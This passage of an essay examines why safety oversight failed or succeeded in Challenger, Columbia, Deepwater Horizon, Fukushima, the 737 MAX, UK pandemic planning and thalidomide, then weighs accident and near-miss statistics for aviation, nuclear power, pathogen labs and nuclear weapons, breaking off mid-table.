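The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, forecasters expected about 26°F at liftoff. The coldest booster joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on a conference call Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below that temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

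Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. One executive, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then changed its advice and supported the launch. Lund later testified that the company normally had to prove a flight was safe, but that evening it had found itself trying, without success, to prove that the motor would fail.

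Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle office at Marshall, decided not to tell his superiors in the program about the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The managers had also compared only the flights with O-ring damage, whose joint temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If cold made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(24,4), or about 1 in 300.

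A safety specialist might have noticed the problem, but nobody invited one to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware he was checking.

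### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. He reported their answers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report on the Challenger accident. Working engineers generally said about 1 in 100. Managers said 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

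The engineers did not all agree, however. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Some of these figures come from informal interviews, so they may not represent what engineers in general believed.

Feynman cited the flight record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which was stronger evidence than the engineers' opinions. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. NASA's managers replied that a crewed vehicle was different, but they had no test results to support an estimate as low as theirs. By the rule in the first section, 24 flights without a loss show only that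 the risk per flight is probably below about 12%.

Feynman also objected to how managers interpreted the damage. On one earlier flight, gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers did not expect any crack, so they no longer know how much margin it has.

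Later flights fit the engineers' figure much better. Columbia, which broke apart in 2003 on the program's 113th flight, was the second shuttle lost. If each flight carried a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 113 flights would be about 31%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be less than one in a million.

### Vaughan's explanation, and Columbia as a test

The Rogers Commission emphasized that senior officials had not heard the warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why the people who had heard them kept approving flights, and her answer was the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes this as a process in which departures from safety rules become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

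On her account, the accident did not require managers to be reckless or break any rules. An O-ring burned a little, and the shuttle returned safely. Engineers calculated how much burning a ring could survive, and the next review accepted that amount. When a ring burned more, they repeated the calculation. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, but nobody compared the latest damage with the original requirement, which allowed no burning at all.

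If the main problem was that information was not passed on, NASA needed better reporting. If Vaughan is right, it also needed someone outside the program who could refuse to accept the latest damage as normal.

In its own account from about 1987, NASA describes a new safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The safety staff at Marshall Space Flight Center no longer worked under the engineering director. NASA also planned to increase its safety staff by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988, and it set up a channel through which employees could report dangers without going through their managers.

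About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, foam insulation from its fuel tank hit the left wing and made a hole. Spaceflight Now reports that engineers asked for close-up satellite images of the wing and were turned down. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, 2003, hot air entered through the hole, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it. But the part of the tank that shed foam in the accident had also shed it on about a tenth of the earlier flights where that part was visible, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers classified the event as less serious than earlier ones and kept flying.

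The board also explained why the reforms had not prevented this. The head of the safety office set policy and gave advice but did not run the safety work, and the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle program for funding. NASA had therefore created the office the Rogers Commission asked for, but had not given it the independence that was its purpose.

Columbia is strong evidence for Vaughan's explanation because most of the people had changed by then and NASA had tried to fix its reporting. It isn't an entirely independent test, since the board used her ideas in its analysis. The board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one about O-rings before Challenger. An agency that waits for its engineers to sound alarmed could miss a danger that they too have come to regard as normal.

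According to Warwick in FlightGlobal, the Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Foam came off the tank again on the first flight back, in 2005, and NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without a loss before it retired in 2011, but there was about a two-in-three chance of such a run even if the risk had stayed at 2 losses in 113 flights.

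### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days. The National Commission on the spill, which published *Deep Water* in January 2011, blamed BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton for the mistakes that led to the blowout, and the federal government for failing to supervise the companies.

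The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. Its leaders knew that politicians of both parties wanted the revenue, and delaying a well for safety reasons would reduce it. For years the service tried to make companies adopt formal safety-management plans, but the industry objected and the plans stayed voluntary.

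Its inspectors also lacked training. Some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting, a clear example of the skill problem described in the first section.

Several warnings went unheeded before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Halliburton's tests had suggested that a cement mixture very similar to the one used at the Macondo well would be unstable, and it had sent BP some of those results the month before the explosion. Neither company acted on them. Four months before the explosion, gas had entered a Transocean well in the North Sea in similar circumstances. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. On the day of the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown them the cement had failed. Federal rules did not require the test or specify how to interpret it.

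Within 18 months, the Interior Department split the service into an office to collect revenue, a bureau to handle leasing and another to enforce safety rules. It also made safety-management plans compulsory. Congress did much less, and in 2012 the commission's former members gave its response a D.

### Fukushima

An earthquake on March 11, 2011, sent a tsunami about 14 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. The water flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012, the commission concluded that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster".

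The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, TEPCO, and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that waves could reach 15.7 meters, though the plant was designed for waves of less than six meters. Managers doubted the calculation and asked for more research. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not strengthened the plant but did not order it to.

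The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often took jobs in the industry when they retired. The Diet commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the 1990s, for example, another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that operators did not have to prepare for a long loss of power, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

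Japan replaced the regulator in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new body wrote stricter standards and applied them to existing plants. In November 2024 it blocked a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi argued in 2019 that closing Japan's reactors as a precaution after the Fukushima accident caused more deaths than the accident itself. They argued that the closures raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less and more of them died from the cold. Their estimate depends on how they separate the effect of prices from other causes. The Diet commission's report could not have included such deaths.

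### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation in September 2020.

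Boeing's own employees had done many of the safety checks. Under delegated certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's employees know the aircraft far better than most officials, and the FAA could not afford to hire enough people to replace them. But Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software activated by mistake, and Boeing judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the House committee that investigated the MAX crashes found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing also wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount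 of $1 million per plane if the MAX required it.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

However, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and worth keeping. Delegation had also been part of American aviation for decades, during which flying became much safer. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, gave the FAA more say over who represents it, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those representatives.

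In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA used its power to set conditions on the company and limited how many of the planes Boeing could build each month. It raised the limit from 38 to 42 in October 2025. A few weeks earlier, it had let Boeing resume some of the final safety approvals for individual planes, in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken that job away from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the larger 787.

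The criminal case against Boeing over the crashes ended without a conviction. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and it avoided prosecution by paying and promising to improve. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that the company had broken that agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department settled again without a guilty plea, and in November the judge dismissed the charge, though he criticized the settlement. By the start of 2026, Boeing had regained part of its delegated authority.

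### Covid-19 in Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong disease. Shortly before the pandemic, experts had ranked the country among the best prepared in the world. Its only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. The strategy assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so it concentrated on coping with the deaths and included few measures to stop transmission.

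In 2016, officials rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently spread through hospitals in South Korea. The rehearsal, Exercise Alice, raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the answers did not lead to a system that could do either on a large scale. The inquiry blamed a confusing set of committees with overlapping duties, and advisers who rarely challenged one another's assumptions.

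Splitting responsibility among many bodies was a problem because a civil servant could attend meetings about pandemics for years and reasonably believe that another committee was dealing with contact tracing.

The inquiry's second main report, published in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. It called the response "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as a lost month. Citing modeling, it said that starting England's first lockdown a week earlier, on March 16, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave, or 48%. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have responded to an earlier lockdown, and it does not account for the harm from a longer one. The report also found that ministers might have avoided a lockdown altogether by introducing milder measures earlier.

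The government promised regular national exercises and ran a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. These exercises will help only if officials act on the results, which they mostly did not do after Exercise Alice.

### Thalidomide, a disaster mostly avoided

Thalidomide was a popular sedative in Europe in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged developing fetuses. About 10,000 children worldwide, many of them in West Germany, were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries.

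In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before. She was unusually well qualified to review it because during the Second World War she had studied how drugs affect pregnant rabbits and their fetuses.

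The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the FDA limited powers. A company had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. But the agency could declare an application incomplete, and the 60 days started again when the company resubmitted it.

Kelsey used this power repeatedly. She and her colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought that the safety studies were poor and that the company could not explain how the body absorbed the drug. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage in adults. She asked the company about it and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Company representatives contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, and some complained that she was being unreasonable, but her superiors supported her.

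Doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects late in 1961, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had delayed approval by insisting on answers that the company couldn't give, and the delay lasted long enough for the doctors abroad to find the evidence.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, could not protect everyone, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation" with almost no supervision. Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, who passed it on to about 20,000 patients. The FDA knew of 17 American children whose injuries were linked to the drug, and some of their mothers had taken it abroad.

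Congress closed much of this gap in October 1962 by requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, show that it worked, and get patients' consent for trials. Critics such as the economist Sam Peltzman later argued that the new rules delayed useful drugs and cost more than they saved.

Kelsey's success depended on a rule that the company could not sell thalidomide while her questions were unanswered, so she did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Lund and his colleagues at Thiokol had to prove that launching was unsafe. American officials who review AI models under Executive Order 14409 have the same burden, since a developer can release its model even if the officials still have questions.

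### The cases against the five conditions

| Case | Someone responsible | Could see the danger | Had the skill | Independent | Acted in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, but top officials did not hear the warnings | Yes, at Marshall and Thiokol | Yes, among engineers; safety staff were too few | No | No |
| Columbia | Yes, on paper | Partly; managers refused images | Yes, among engineers | No; the program paid its safety staff | No |
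| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Partly; tests stayed with the companies | No | No; the agency also raised revenue | No |
| Fukushima | Yes, but each side waited for the other | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 737 MAX | Shared with Boeing | Not before the first crash; yes after it | Partly; Boeing knew more | Weak | No; after the second crash |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Too many bodies | Partly; for influenza | Yes, but narrow | Not the main problem | No |
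| Thalidomide | Yes, Kelsey | Partly; she saw gaps in the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the trials |

Independence was missing or weak in five of the six disasters, but skill was usually present. In most cases, someone in the organization was knowledgeable but lacked the authority to stop the work, or depended on someone who wanted it to continue. Covid was the exception, because the British scientists who mistakenly planned for influenza had no company to please.

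### Hindsight and selection

These judgments are easier to make after a disaster. On the call before Challenger's launch, a participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the case that cold was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to correct for hindsight by looking at each foam strike as NASA's staff had seen it at the time. The staff saw a strike, then several flights without trouble, then another strike, among many other faults that needed attention.

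Kelsey's reputation also benefits from hindsight. If thalidomide had proved safe, people might remember her, if at all, as the official who kept a useful sedative off the market for 18 months because of paperwork.

Selection is a bigger problem for estimating how often institutions fail. The first six rows of the table, like the example of the two exploded chemical plants in the first section, leave out every case that ended well, so they can't show how often regulators mishandle a warning. NASA's managers made a similar mistake with the O-rings when they looked only at flights with damage.

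The Columbia board's report contains a small part of the missing evidence, because it mentions some warnings that NASA did act on. Although NASA accepted burned O-rings and falling foam, it stopped launching, sometimes for months, until it had fixed other faults that had a clear link to losing a mission, including damaged wiring and cracked metal parts in the shuttle's plumbing. These decisions get only a few lines because the report is about an accident, and these faults killed nobody.

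The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicenter of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, and it was hit by a tsunami of about 13 meters, but its owner had built it on higher ground and it shut down safely. Both plants had the same regulator, which had been captured by the industry it oversaw, so regulatory capture did not make a disaster inevitable. It left safety to the judgment of each company, and Onagawa's owner judged better than Fukushima's.

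The offshore oil commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, which suggests that regulation contributed to the gap. Differences in weather, types of work and reporting could explain part of the gap, but it includes ordinary years without a rig explosion or an inquiry.

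## Safety statistics and records of near misses

Measuring how often institutions fail requires counting uneventful days as well as disasters. Four technologies have records long enough to try this: airliners, nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and nuclear weapons. Aviation has the best data, and its safety record is very good.

### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, measures airline safety by the number of passenger boardings per passenger death. Deaths per mile would be a worse measure because most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so an airline could improve its figure just by flying longer routes.

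His latest study, with Jan Reig Torra, covers the years up to 2022. In the table, the figures for the first period and the last two come from MIT News, and those for the decades between come from an MIT News summary of press coverage.

| Period | Boardings worldwide for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
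| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. The improvement didn't slow as flying got safer, according to Fortune (2025).

A single year's figures can make flying look safer or more dangerous than it is. In *Airline Safety*, Barnett (2019) notes that accidents killed only seven of the four billion people who flew in 2017, but warns against concluding that flying had become equally safe everywhere. The risk in the most dangerous group of countries is still far higher than in the United States or Europe, although it also fell by about half in 2018–2022.

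Airline passenger deaths in 2025 were not out of line with the recent average, although the year's crashes looked like a reversal of earlier safety gains. The two worst, near Washington in January and in Ahmedabad, India, in June, killed about 290 passengers in total. That was far worse than 2017, but at the 2018–2022 death rate, about 365 of the roughly five billion passengers airlines now carry each year would die.

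### Why flying became safer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It can't write safety rules or fine anyone, so it has no past decisions of its own to defend, and it often criticizes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules. Under international agreements, these investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

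Confidential reporting in aviation grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

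In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake, or sees one, can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff remove the names and look for patterns. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. People have sent in more than two million reports.

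Airlines and regulators also made industry-wide changes in response to individual accidents. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1978 a United plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel but hadn't insisted. Airlines then began training junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

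It is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths came from regulation, because nobody tested its effect in an experiment. Jet engines also became more reliable, simulators and weather radar improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. In the late 1990s, the American government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study past accidents and agree on remedies. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years and, by its own count, achieved 83%. Worldwide, the risk only halved from the decade before 1998 to the decade after. The periods don't match exactly, but the comparison gives some reason to think that the team's work helped.

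Reporting near misses prevents accidents only if someone acts on the reports. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed existing records of flights there since October 2021 and found 85 occasions, about two a month, when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this data before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

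The long decline in aviation deaths is still the best evidence that public bodies and companies can manage a dangerous technology well. The same period includes the 737 MAX crashes, which show how badly those institutions can fail in a particular case.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power kills very few people per unit of electricity, but reactor cores have melted more often than early official estimates implied.

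The research website Our World in Data estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03. The nuclear estimate is based on around 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths resulted from the evacuation.

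The death toll from Chernobyl is disputed. International agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation, and some critics of nuclear power put the total across Europe as high as 60,000. Even 60,000 deaths would raise nuclear power's death rate only to about 0.6 per terawatt-hour of electricity, still far below the rates for coal and gas.

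The other record concerns core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. In 1975 the Rasmussen Report, a US government study, estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later adopted a goal of less than 1 in 10,000. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined 20,000 years or so. Five large reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011), a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

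Counting Fukushima as three separate failures is a little unfair, because one tsunami caused them all. If it counts as one accident, there have been three in 20,000 reactor-years. At the Rasmussen rate, the expected number would be one, with about an 8% chance of three or more. At the NRC's limit, it would be two, with about a 32% chance of three or more. Three accidents are therefore consistent with the NRC's goal but cast some doubt on the older Rasmussen estimate, though that estimate was for American reactors. The record would be worse if it included partial meltdowns in small early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

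Both sets of figures can be right because a melted core usually kills few people. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and researchers have found no deaths clearly attributable to the accident. Reactors also produce a lot of electricity between accidents, about 100,000 terawatt-hours so far, or 20,000 for each melted core. On Our World in Data's assumptions, that comes to about 550 deaths per melted core. Producing the same amount of electricity from coal would have killed about half a million people.

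A government choosing between types of power station should look mainly at deaths, along with the cost and the land that an accident can make uninhabitable. The number of reactor cores that have melted is a better measure of how well regulators understood the technology, and by that measure their record is mediocre. Engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown by listing the chains of failures that could cause one and multiplying the probabilities, so they leave out any chain that nobody has thought of. They can also miss a single cause that disables several backups at once, as flooding from the tsunami did at Fukushima.

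Near misses offer a partial check on those estimates. The NRC's analysts estimate the chance that each serious incident at an American reactor would have ended in core damage. One of the worst was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The analysts put the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 1 in 170.

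Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002 after the owner objected. Statistics on deaths don't include this episode.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

No government or international body keeps a complete worldwide count of laboratory accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and online reports. It reports 309 infections that people caught while working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

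Most of these accidents were small. Half the infections were with a common kind of *Salmonella*, and one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of them. Most of the escapes infected nobody. But in 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing, exposing 747 people and infecting 11. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had reportedly used expired disinfectant, released *Brucella* bacteria that infected 10,528 people, about 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review.

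Laboratories seem to have become safer since the mid-20th century. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. In a newer review, Blacksell and colleagues think that better practices may have reduced the numbers, but they warn that their own count could be "the tip of the iceberg". Their review could include only publicly reported accidents, whereas the 1951 researchers asked the laboratories directly.

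Canadian laboratories have a legal duty to report infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years. The worldwide review includes only three Canadian infections in about 22 years, so the official system recorded about 11 times as many per year. A later worldwide search, extended to 2024, found 712 infections, more than twice the earlier total. The three extra years are unlikely to explain all of that increase.

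For the same reason, the review can't be used to rank countries. It lists 238 infections in the United States and 11 in China, but the United States has many laboratories and its scientists publish a lot about their accidents.

The United States has much better figures for the most dangerous organisms. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with select agents such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. It has all four grades of oversight power, because institutions must register and pass an inspection before starting, and officials can later suspend their registration. At the end of 2024 the program covered 230 institutions and 8,902 approved people, all of whom had undergone an FBI records check. It carried out 196 inspections that year and suspended nobody.

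The Federal Select Agent Program's report on 2024, dated September 2025 in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, lists 273 releases. A release can be as minor as a spill outside a safety cabinet. Institutions gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment, and none of the releases made anyone ill. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported 639 releases and 11 infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

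Reports have roughly tripled, from about 91 a year to 273, while known infections have fallen to zero. The increase does not show that the danger has tripled, because unregistered laboratories, many of them in hospitals, submitted 190 of the 273 reports. A hospital technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained a select agent. Registered laboratories, which know what they are handling, submitted the other 83.

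The program also states that no laboratory worker has died from select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, but this claim doesn't cover strains exempt from the rules. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died after catching plague from bacteria he was studying. Plague bacteria are a select agent, but the rules exempted the weakened strain he worked with.

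All these figures rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds earlier lists incomplete partly for this reason. A technician may not notice an exposure, or may assume she caught the resulting illness at home.

A bigger limitation is that small infections are poor evidence about the accident people fear most, a pandemic. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Researchers still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. If it did, that one accident killed more people than all other laboratory accidents in history combined, and nearly all of the harm would be missing from the reassuring counts.

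### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. For much of that time, governments had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and moved many of them by plane, truck and submarine. This is a remarkable record, but until the 1990s few outsiders knew how often things had gone wrong.

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified military records and interviewed officers for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Several of his discoveries come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces were on high alert:

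- On October 25 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots started out in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear.
- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles but went ahead with the launch of a missile already prepared for a test, an episode that Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) also recounts. A Soviet observer could have taken it for the first shot of a war.
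- On October 28 radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Tampa, Florida. Someone had been running a training tape of such an attack just as a satellite came into view. Officers became confident that the report was false when Tampa didn't explode.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rushing to get new missiles ready wired around some of the safeguards against an unauthorized launch.

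*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study from the London think tank Chatham House, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when governments or officers came near to using nuclear weapons. In one, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet fighters chased it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. Each American fighter pilot was alone in the cockpit and could physically have fired one without anyone's permission.

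Computers and sensors caused several later alarms. In November 1979 American warning systems displayed data from an exercise as if it were a real Soviet attack. In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused another false alarm. According to Lewis and colleagues, an aide telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 220 missiles were coming, then called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from notifying Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no missiles.

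In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported it as a false alarm. He later suggested that the satellite had picked up reflected sunlight.

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In January 1968, another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

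Sagan points out that the plane's job was to watch the American warning radar at Thule. If it had crashed into the radar station, commanders could have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

### Safeguards or luck?

Defenders of the system can argue that it worked, because operators checked each alarm against other radars and the bombs' safety devices held. A warning system sensitive enough to detect an attack will probably also give some false alarms.

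Lewis and colleagues put more weight on luck and on individuals who used their own judgment, often against orders. For example, Soviet procedure required Petrov to report the warning of an attack to his superiors. A more obedient officer would have done so, leaving frightened leaders a few minutes to decide how to respond.

If each of the 13 incidents had had an even chance of ending in use, the chance of getting through all of them without use would have been 1 in 8,192, so the odds were better than even. But by the 95% standard from the first section, 13 incidents without use show only that the average chance of use was below about 21% per incident. That is consistent with excellent safeguards, but also with a great deal of luck.

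The 13 incidents may not be the only ones. The Canadian Pugwash Group lists 20 mishaps that might have started a war and calls them only a fraction of the false alarms. Very little is public about China or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn against treating Britain and the United States as the most careless countries simply because they have released more information.

Pilots are promised leniency when they report a mistake, but people who work with nuclear weapons often have reason to keep quiet. Chatham House describes how harsh inspections and punishments can create a culture of fear in which staff hide errors and commanders cover them up. In 2014 the US Air Force suspended 34 officers responsible for launching nuclear missiles over cheating on proficiency tests.

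### What 81 years without an explosion can prove

The same 95% standard limits the yearly chance, *p*, of a nuclear explosion in war or by accident, assuming that *p* never changes and that each year is independent of the others. For 81 clean years, the limit is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6% a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one explosion in the next 30 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.036)³⁰, or about 67%.

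The 67% is not a forecast. It is the top of a range that goes down to nearly zero, and the record fits the safer values better:

| Risk per year | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of an explosion in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
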